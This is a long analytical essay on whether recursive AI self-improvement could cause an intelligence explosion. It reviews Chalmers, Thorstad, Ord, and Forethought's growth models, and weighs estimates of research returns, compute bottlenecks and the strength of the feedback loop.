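By Chalmers's count, about four of the 26 commentaries endorsed the singularity as likely, about eleven were sympathetic, and about seven rejected it outright. The journal had invited the contributors, so the count wasn't a poll of experts. Only three of the seven that rejected it engaged with his premises in detail.

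The philosopher Jesse Prinz used the argument against itself. He argued that if a singularity is likely, superintelligent beings have probably already run vast numbers of simulated worlds, and people today are probably living in one. On his account, those beings would destroy humanity before it built a superintelligence that could threaten them. Chalmers replied that they would run most of their simulations in bulk and unobserved, as scientists leave a program running overnight, and would have little to fear from these simulations. Prinz also thought that humanity might destroy itself through disease, weapons or damage to the environment. Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and said he was happy with a conclusion that holds if no defeaters occur.

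That is a fair defence of the argument, but a forecaster can't use it. Anyone estimating the probability of superintelligence by 2036 has to lower the estimate for every war, ban or shortage that might prevent it.

Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and human culture keeps developing, so people would reach superhuman levels anyway given enough time. Chalmers replied that 300 years of the Flynn effect would add only 90 points, which is AI+ at best. Hanson could make his objection only because "within centuries" leaves so much time for other changes, whereas the Flynn effect would add only about three points in ten years.

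Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, argued that a series of ever smaller gains approaches a limit, as in the table's halving case. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude this, since each machine in the sequence has to beat its creator by at least δ. But the definitions don't guarantee that such machines can be built, and if gains shrink below δ, the sequence ends. Chalmers's better reply is that speed and numbers might keep growing even if intelligence stopped. He imagined a system that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, and judged that it would be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, if not mice.

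Several other objections did not apply to the argument. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that superintelligence doesn't require one, because a single class can include minds as different as a mouse's and Einstein's. Other critics said that AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers answered that if intelligence needs these things, engineers can build them in.

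A teacher in an audience at Berkeley challenged Good's reasoning by applying it to teaching. A superteacher would be someone trained to surpass every existing teacher. Since training teachers is a form of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, although the argument has the same form as Good's. This is probably because a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because pupils' brains set limits that no teacher can remove. AI designers may escape those limits because they can change the system itself, but whether they do depends on facts about AI design that Good's reasoning alone can't establish.

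Chalmers thought his case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

### Thorstad on diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the assumption that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond an average person's. He points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In ten years it would grow only 32-fold.

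Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are deeper and more wary. Research on drugs, crops and computer chips has become harder in the same way. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove the difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves. Even a small decline in returns would matter a great deal if it compounded over many generations.

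Thorstad's second main worry is bottlenecks. Suppose a piece of research takes ten hours, and AI can speed up nine of them but not the tenth. Even if those nine hours shrank to nothing, the work would still take an hour, so it could never go more than ten times as fast. He expects some steps to be hard to speed up, such as mining materials, building factories and generating power.

He also makes two good points against the Turing example. It comes from the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so it is weak evidence about returns after dozens of rounds of improvement. Intelligence also differs from design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still couldn't have designed a computer. Without this example, Chalmers's paper contains hardly any evidence for the proportionality thesis.

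In the working paper abstract of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible". In the published abstract he changed this to "undersupported", which fits his arguments better, since a thesis without much evidence can still be true. He still writes, though, that the falsity of the hypothesis should be uncontroversial. He argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden of proof on believers. That is reasonable for a claim about sustained, explosive growth, but less so for a claim that machines will become somewhat better than people.

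Thorstad concedes part of this, writing that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His bottleneck example also allows for a great deal of change. If AI research could go at most ten times as fast, growth would not be infinite, but ten years of research could still be done in one.

Another of his arguments depends on the choice of scale. He cites evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in the Elo ratings of chess and Go programs. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in those odds. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence, so we can't tell from these results whether intelligence grows slowly. Chalmers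 noticed this problem with rescaled measures, and it affects his critics' arguments as much as his own.

### Weaker versions of the claim

The main published response is *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author. They distinguish weak and strong versions of the hypothesis and argue that the weak one has much better support and would be nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend strong growth with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model. A similar argument appears in a talk titled *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* According to its abstract, the most extreme scenarios are "highly improbable", but self-improvement could credibly bring changes that matter for safety within a short time.

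Thorstad objects to this kind of retreat. The description of his interview on the Into AI Safety podcast, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, mentions people who "keep backpedaling to weaker versions when challenged". But people should retreat to a weaker claim when the evidence doesn't support a stronger one, and they go wrong only if they keep conclusions that depended on the stronger claim. Someone who defends a few years of faster progress hasn't thereby supported the claim that a machine will be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above mice.

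Davidson and his co-author assume that twice as many AI researchers would supply about twice as much research effort. When the co-author shared the paper online, a commenter objected that identical copies would have the same blind spots, so a company staffed entirely by them would be a "groupthink factory". The co-author asked readers to imagine a machine that could duplicate a talented researcher called Ava. Her copies could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept less and less able candidates.

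This is a good answer for a few copies, and the commenter agreed that a couple of extra Avas would increase output roughly in proportion. They still disagreed about large numbers, and neither had evidence from thousands of copies working together, let alone the millions a leading company might be able to run. As AI systems become capable enough at research, companies could test this by running different numbers of copies on the same research programme and comparing the results.

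### Possibility and prediction

Chalmers asked whether an intelligence explosion was possible and what would follow if it was. He spent much of his paper on the consequences, including how to give machines acceptable values and whether a person could survive being copied into a computer. The missing date matters little for these questions. He argued in 2012 that if there were even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred or so people should be thinking hard about it. That argument is persuasive, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the chance is 1% or 50%.

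Events by 2036 are unlikely to refute his argument. His premises allow centuries for human-level AI to arrive, so its absence by then would not contradict them. If it has been built and progress then stalls, the cause may be a defeater, or superintelligence may still arrive within the decades he allowed. Philosophers have also done little to narrow the range of dates. The survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that, despite some efforts, the assumptions behind the idea "have not been investigated in detail".

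A technical treatment has to replace "soon after" with measurable quantities. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, concentrates on the generation time, which is how long one full turn of the improvement loop takes. Chalmers's induction leaves this quantity out. Ord shows that growth can't head towards a vertical asymptote unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, however large the gains from each generation are.

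Even without Ord's equations, the earlier table gives predictions once we assume a generation time. Suppose the first AI+ were about to arrive and each generation took three months, which would allow 40 generations in ten years. With steady gains of 10%, the last machine would be about 45 times as intelligent as the best human, short of the hundredfold mark. If the gains grew by a fifth each generation, machines would reach that mark in three and a half years. After five generations the scores would be 161 and 200, so observers could start to tell the two cases apart within about a year, if they had agreed on a scale.

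Other people can also check a technical argument in detail. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Davidson and a co-author, cited published estimates of the returns to research (r), the number of times AI software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. A commenter checked the figures against the source and found that the lower end of one range should have been 0.82, not 0.082. The co-author agreed to correct it.

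This precision has a drawback. Ord notes that because intelligence is so hard to measure, recent models have often tracked the computational efficiency of AI instead. He says such a model describes a "labour explosion", in which the same chips do more and more work, and that nobody using it has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence. Its users could predict efficiency correctly for ten years and still not know whether machines would surpass people generally.

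## When self-improvement would run away

Better AI can do more research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, but the remaining problems get harder, as Thorstad argued. Economists already have an equation for the balance between these two effects because both apply to technology in general.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate self-improvement with an AI system that writes research papers. One copy writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after takes 18. Two copies need three months to write six papers, and four copies need four and a half months to write 18. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress fizzles out.

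Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and the number needed keeps growing by half with each doubling. Two copies finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

The number of copies doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows less than twofold, and slows down if it grows more. Research gets harder in both cases, because each doubling takes more papers than the last.

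### The growth equation

Let S be the level of AI software. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, say that S doubles when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the system on the same chips. Let E be research effort. The usual equation, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995, is:

growth rate of S = k × E^λ ÷ S^β

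The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when effort increases, and it is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about one and a half times as fast. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of S slows further progress by about a quarter unless effort increases.

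While people do the research, E depends on how many of them companies hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, E rises in proportion to S. Replacing E with S, and letting k absorb the number of chips, gives:

growth rate of S = k × S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. This is the same as saying that r, the returns to research, exceeds 1, since r = λ/β. If the two exponents are equal, S grows exponentially at a steady rate, and if β is larger, growth slows down. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β instead, which passes 1 at the same point.)

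The equation also says how fast the pace changes. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, S grows as follows from a starting level of 1:

| λ − β | Length of each doubling | S after 2 years | S after 5 years | S after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 times the last | 4.5 | 180 | Infinite at about 93 months |
| 0 | Always 12 months | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |
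| −0.2 | 1.15 times the last | 3.7 | 16 | 95 |

In the first row, the doublings take 12 months, 10.4 months, 9.1 months and so on. The whole series adds up to about 93 months, which is where the vertical asymptote lies. The three rows are hard to tell apart at first, because after two years they differ by only about a fifth, and measurements of AI software are rarely that accurate.

The 93 months start only when AI does all the research, which would have to happen by about the spring of 2029 for the asymptote in this example to come before the end of 2036.

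An r above 1 doesn't guarantee fast progress. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimates imply a β of 0.25 and a λ of 0.3, which is already reduced to account for research also needing computing power. These give an r of 1.2, but λ − β is only 0.05, so each doubling takes 97% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 12 months, the asymptote would be about 29 years away. If it took 11 days, roughly what they expect once AI takes over the research, the asymptote would be about 11 months away. Anyone who uses the equation to support the ten-year claim therefore has to defend the starting speed as well as r.

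### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers can estimate r today because human research should follow the same equation. If research effort grows by a steady percentage each year, software eventually grows r times as fast. If software grew faster, new ideas would become harder to find too quickly for the extra effort to compensate, and growth would slow. So if the number of researchers doubles every two years while software doubles every year, r is 2.

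The main estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the methods, and Eth and Davidson list the central figures for the software fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
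| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |

The chess figure has the best data. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, measure how much each change improves its play. Epoch worked out how much extra computing time would have brought the same improvement, and measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran. The estimate of 0.83 has a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1.

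For each of the other four software fields, Epoch had only one average growth rate, and it measured effort by counting people who published papers. The central estimates are all above 1, but none is reliably above 1. For image recognition, the range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. That estimate is also for the efficiency of training a system, while the growth equation uses the efficiency of running one. Epoch gave the most weight to chess and concluded that the data were not strong evidence for a runaway in software alone.

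Researchers at Forethought reach higher numbers by adjusting these estimates. Eth and Davidson first put r between about 1 and 4, then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the number of chips stops growing. Davidson and Houlden show each step of their adjustment:

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Start with Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Count the more capable models that efficient training makes possible | 2.8 |
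| Add improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting | 4 |
| Allow for computing power for experiments that no longer grows | 3 |
| Remove the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware used to bring | 1.7 |
| Allow for worse returns by 2030 as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

These adjustments are all reasonable, but several are large enough to decide the answer. Davidson and Houlden doubled r in the second row as a compromise between a factor of 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, the same steps end at about 0.6. Without the adjustment for hardware scale, they end at about 2.1. Davidson and Houlden account for this uncertainty with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives r about a 60% chance of being above 1. This seems a fair summary of the evidence, so we don't know which side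 of the threshold AI research is on.

### From r to years of progress

Davidson and Houlden used this range in a simulation. The simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They assumed that software progress would then immediately become 2 to 32 times faster than in recent years, with 8 as the middle value. One of their sources for this assumption was a survey that only five AI researchers answered.

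They also assumed that software has a ceiling, and that r falls steadily to zero as S approaches it. They estimated that training the first such AI system would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years of learning, so AI could improve by that factor just by learning as efficiently as people do. They then guessed how far a learner could improve on the brain, for example by studying only relevant material. They put the ceiling between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the starting level, and called this "a massive remaining uncertainty".

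In about 60% of the simulations, AI made at least three years of progress, at recent rates, within one year. In about 20%, it made at least ten years of progress in that time. The researchers thought 30 years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works.

The initial jump in pace accounts for more of the progress in these results than the term "explosion" suggests. With every input at its middle value, the equations give about 26 doublings of software in the first year, compared with four in a normal year. A constant pace of eight times normal would have given 32. The pace rises by only about a sixth after the initial jump, peaks after eight doublings and then falls as r drops below 1. Without the feedback, the growing difficulty of research would allow only about 11 doublings, so in this middle case the feedback mostly keeps progress from slowing down. The most extreme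 results come from runs with high values of r and a distant ceiling.

### Why an asymptote needs ever-shorter generations

The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, as if each small improvement immediately helped researchers find the next one. Ord objects that real feedback comes in steps. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound has to cross the room before it is amplified again, so the volume rises in steps. Over 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, which is short enough to ignore. In AI, a better training method doesn't help with research until somebody has trained a model with it, which can take months.

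If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date. Each one adds a finite amount, so the total gain by then is also finite, even if the gains are enormous and grow with every generation.

An asymptote therefore needs infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough to keep the total finite. Halving it each time is quick enough, as in the speed explosion Chalmers described. Generations of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (12 divided by one, two, three, four and so on) also shrink towards zero, but their total eventually passes any number of months, so the curve has no asymptote.

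Ord's theorem also requires the gains to add up without limit, and both conditions must hold. Software with generation times of 12/n would never reach an asymptote, even if it multiplied by a larger factor each time. If the times shrank only slightly faster, it could reach one even with each gain smaller than the last, as long as the gains still added up without limit.

In the example where λ − β is 0.2, the smooth curve reaches infinity at 93 months. Suppose instead that training always takes 12 months, and that an improvement helps with research only when the next system is ready. The first generation doubles S, the second multiplies it by 2.15, the fifth by 2.9 and the tenth by 9. At 93 months, S is about 1,000 times its starting level instead of infinite. After ten years it is about 300,000 times its starting level, still 300 times what steady doubling would have achieved.

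Alternatively, suppose that each generation exactly doubles S and that the generations get shorter, as in the first row of the table, until they reach a minimum of three months. They reach it after ten doublings, which take just under six years. From then on, S grows 16-fold every year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

Ord thinks something like this second case is quite plausible. Progress would begin at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortened the time between generations, settle into much faster exponential growth, and then level off near some ceiling. An AI system can already rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but such short feedback loops improve only a small part of the system, and Ord expects them to run out of gains if the model itself doesn't change.

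### Can training keep getting faster?

Eth and Davidson anticipated part of this objection. A company that learns to train models 30 times more efficiently could use some of the gain to make the training run three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. If it did this repeatedly, training would speed up along with everything else. Davidson and Houlden added this to their simulation, and it barely changed the chance of three years of progress in one year, which was 57% with retraining and 56% without.

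A rough research note from Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, found a larger delay from retraining when the first training run was long. With a 100-day first run, the explosion took about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months in all but the most extreme cases. With a 30-day first run, it took about twice as long.

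These results are compatible with Ord's theorem. If a 100-day training run halves in length five times, it takes about three days, and software could improve enormously along the way. Ord's argument is about what happens once training can't get any shorter. It rules out a true asymptote, which few people expected anyway, but it rules out a few years of dramatic progress only if the minimum generation time is long, and nobody knows how long it is.

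### Faster than exponential, with no asymptote

In the usual equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a finite date. Ord shows that this comes from the form of the equation. If AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, its growth would be faster than any exponential because the growth rate keeps rising, but capability would still be finite on every date.

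Even a smooth equation can produce such growth. If each AI researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, their number grows doubly exponentially. A quantity that squares every year grows this way, going from 10 to 100 to 10,000 to 100 million. According to Ord, Ray Kurzweil, the person most closely associated with the singularity, preferred this form because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. He therefore thought a mathematical singularity was unlikely.

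Smooth equations produce this kind of growth only with a rather special formula. If improvement comes in separate generations that can't become arbitrarily short, it happens whenever the gain from each generation grows more than in proportion to the current level. It is then the normal form of runaway growth, and models that use only the standard equation leave it out.

Even if growth rates are rising, a forecaster therefore can't calculate a date for the singularity by extending the curve, because the curve may not lead to a singularity. Ord goes further and argues that no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion is under way, or rule one out, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. An r above 1 this year is some evidence for an explosion, but r could fall next year.

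### What deserves the name

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. This definition is clear, but it makes the term almost useless for describing the world. Ord points out that the few quantities that could reach infinity might do so without dramatic effects. If a system fails at one task in ten, then one in a hundred, and then never, the average number of tasks between failures becomes infinite, but its reliability has only risen from 90% to 100%. METR's time horizon, the length of task a system can complete with a given success rate, is somewhat similar. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect performance on the kinds of computer work METR tests, but such a system might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

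Cunningham and colleagues have a more useful term, "self-sustaining acceleration", for progress that speeds up because of AI alone, without more human researchers or chips. Their rough calculation suggests that AI hasn't reached this point. Self-sustaining acceleration is close to what I. J. Good had in mind, and it would be reasonable to call it an explosion if it lasted long enough to make progress several times faster, even if the equation had no asymptote.

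By that standard, the example with 12-month training runs is an explosion, even though no generation takes less time than the one before. S takes a year to double at first but less than four months by the tenth generation. Davidson and Houlden's middle case isn't an explosion, despite their paper's title, because nearly all of the acceleration comes from the initial jump. A fizzle isn't one either, though it could look like one for a while. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year.

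A large, steady speed-up also doesn't meet the definition, though Ord thinks making research ten times faster could be dangerous on its own. In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2026, he explained why he thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

He also proposes requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Outsiders could then see whether the loop was getting shorter without having to agree on how to measure intelligence.

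## What could slow the loop

In the growth equation, extra AI researchers always speed up progress at least a little, even after Davidson and Houlden allow for a shortage of chips. But if a million AI researchers are all waiting for the same chips to finish an experiment, adding another million may not speed up progress.

### Too few chips

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements if it can't. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which term fits research labour and computing power. They replaced research effort in the growth equation with a function of both:

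growth rate of A = θ × F(K, L)^λ ÷ A^β

A is the quality of a company's algorithms, K is the computing power it uses for research, L is its research labour, human and artificial, and θ (theta) sets the overall pace. The function F is:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ (gamma) says how much computing power matters relative to labour, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which says how easily one can replace the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). If the two weights are equal and the number of chips stays fixed, extra labour raises research effort as follows:

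| Increase in labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 2.9 times | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 266 times | 32 times | 17 times | 2.0 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 250,000 times | 1,000 times | 88 times | 2.0 times |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 512 times at most | 2 times at most |

Whitfill and Wu derived a condition for an explosion in each case. If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, as in the original equation. If σ equals 1, λ × (1−γ) must exceed β. If σ is below 1, chips eventually cap research effort, and an explosion is possible only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. They find this implausible because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

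These conditions are about growth without limit, so they are a poor guide to a ten-year window. Over that period, how far σ is below 1 matters more than whether it is below 1. At a σ of 0.9, effort is capped at 512 times its original level. At 0.5, the first tenfold increase in labour uses up most of the possible gain.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between people and chips from 2014 to 2024. The price of computing power fell steeply relative to wages in those years. If chips can replace people, a company minimising its costs should have bought many more chips per employee. The 27 observations each covered one company in one year. Staff numbers came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and the price of computing power from cloud rental rates. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard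 error of 0.34, so labour and computing power looked like strong substitutes.

They then estimated σ again, this time assuming that researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models, which had grown enormously. Under that assumption, progress depends on how many such experiments a company can run, so they replaced K with research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The formula does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

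Both estimates start from the fact that the companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing, but they measure its price differently. The first uses the price of computation, which fell. When companies spend a larger share of their money on something as it gets cheaper, that suggests they are using it to replace other things, in this case labour. The second uses the price of an experiment at the size of the leading models, which rose faster than wages. Spending a larger share on such experiments even as they became more expensive suggests that labour can't replace them.

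The second estimate is based on very little information about experiments. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same in every observation, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs that year, though the two figures may define research differently. A constant ratio of nine would have given the same estimate of σ, but when sources disagree this much about one year, nobody can be confident that the ratio stayed constant over ten years.

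The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below their threshold and the first estimate is above it.

The paper therefore doesn't settle the value of σ, but it narrows the argument to how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a model a thousandth of the size reliably shows what will happen at full size, a company can test a thousand ideas with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this wouldn't change the conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting large results from small ones, the same chips would support a growing number of useful experiments.

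Some evidence suggests that small experiments have limits. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that better algorithms for the main stage of training improved efficiency by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. In the extreme case, new algorithms would help only while training runs kept growing, so progress would stall once a company stopped adding chips. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies paid them to build large models. If chips ran short, people or AI systems might look for methods that suit small models, as university laboratories already do.

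Chips may not stay scarce either. Researchers at Forethought argue that even if the software loop is too weak alone, AI could still drive an intelligence explosion by improving chip design and chip production. They think a loop that combines software, chip design and chip production is very likely to accelerate eventually. That may not happen by 2036, when the forecast ends, because this loop has the longest delays.

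### Ideas that get harder to find

Even a company with unlimited chips would face the diminishing returns that Thorstad described. New Things Under the Sun's *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder* describes the best-known evidence for this, from the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. Computer chips have improved at a steady 35% a year, but the research effort behind them has grown nearly twentyfold since 1971. For corn and soybeans, research effort rose between sixfold and more than twentyfold, depending on which research is included, but yields grew no faster. But wheat and cotton yields grew steadily for long periods with roughly constant research effort.

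In 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked for the same pattern in AI. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress had sped up, but each unit of progress had required more resources than the one before. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

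The growing research effort needed for each advance is evidence that β is positive, meaning that ideas get harder to find. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion already accept this. An explosion would be ruled out only if ideas got harder to find faster than AI added research effort, which the trend doesn't show by itself. Eth and Davidson look at similar evidence of diminishing returns and conclude that the feedback from AI improving AI research could overcome them.

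In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam used a model based on current data to estimate that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He attributes the shortfall to diminishing returns at every step of improving AI. The losses multiply from one step to the next. In a made-up example, a 10% gain in an AI system's capabilities raises research output by 5%, which raises the next system's capabilities by 2.5%. Each step keeps half of the gain, so the loop returns only a quarter of it and would need to be four times stronger to sustain itself.

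Naam also argues that AI is further from working alone than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on 86% of its internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a project consisted of ten such tasks, and one failure ruined it, a model would finish about one project in five unaided. A model that can detect and correct its own mistakes would do better. Naam accepts that these tasks differ from those in public benchmarks, where models complete tasks that would take a person several hours.

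This evidence is more useful for judging when AI could take over research than whether progress would then run away. Naam expects AI systems to eventually improve themselves without human help, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a more direct test of whether AI runs out of ideas. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Interviews with contributors suggested that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. One explanation is that agents quickly find the easy improvements but can't find the harder ones, even with more time.

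The result suggests that a company can't get unlimited research by spending more on the agents it already has. But the curve comes from a single run on one small model, and an intelligence explosion would depend on better agents as well as more of them. If each new generation found improvements that the last one couldn't, progress could continue even though every generation soon ran out of improvements to find. METR could test this by repeating the experiment with each new model and recording where the gains level off.

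### Steps that stay at human speed

In Thorstad's ten-hour example, one slow hour limited the total speed-up to a factor of ten. The limit is lower when slow steps take up more of the work. Suppose a researcher spends two weeks of a four-week project planning, coding and analysing, and the other two waiting for a model to train. An AI system that does the researcher's part ten times as fast cuts the project to 2.2 weeks, making it 1.8 times as fast. A system that does that part a hundred times as fast makes the project 1.98 times as fast, and no system that speeds up only the researcher's part can make the project more than twice as fast.

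In general, if a fraction f of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes s times as fast:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (f + (1−f) ÷ s)

When half the work stays slow, this formula gives the same results as the last column of the earlier table, where σ was 0.5, so a slow step can limit research in the same way as a scarce input.

The limit is easy to miss early on. In the four-week project, waiting takes half the time at first, but 91% once coding is ten times faster. The first tenfold improvement in coding saves almost two weeks, and the second saves about a day. A company could therefore see a large gain from its first good coding agents and expect another from the next ones, even though most of the benefit has already come.

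The slow fraction can change, though. Researchers can run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, or find ways to train faster. They can also work on other projects while they wait, which gets more research done each month without finishing any single project sooner. But those projects need their own chips, and researchers often need the results of one experiment to choose the next.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found a similar result for invention in general, according to New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022). Growth accelerates rapidly if invention is fully automated, but stays steady if people still have to do some parts and those parts matter enough. Ord showed that growth can approach a vertical asymptote only if generations keep getting shorter, and slow steps also prevent that.

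### How strong is the whole loop?

Limited chips, hard problems and slow steps each weaken the loop at a different point, so estimating only one of them can't show whether progress would keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues combine them using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same.

They draw AI progress as a network of arrows. Better algorithms lead to more capable AI, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Each arrow has an elasticity, and multiplying them gives the strength of the loop. There is also a shorter loop from algorithms directly back to algorithms, because past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder. Once they account for it, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes:

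return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The product is essentially the number in Yudkowsky's fission comparison, because it says how much further improvement each improvement sets off.

The researchers estimated it using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes the return to research equal to 1. They also assumed that better algorithms raise a model's score as much as an equivalent increase in training compute, so tripling efficiency adds about seven points.

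Now suppose a company stops hiring and buying chips. To keep up its pace, those seven points of extra capability must roughly triple its research effort, as a year of hiring and buying did before. That is about 15% more effort for each ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

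The researchers estimate that each point of model improvement has actually raised productivity by about 9%. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, after the models had improved by about 16 points, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is a compounding gain of about 9% per point. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. They also note that research output rises by less than researchers' productivity, because research needs more than labour.

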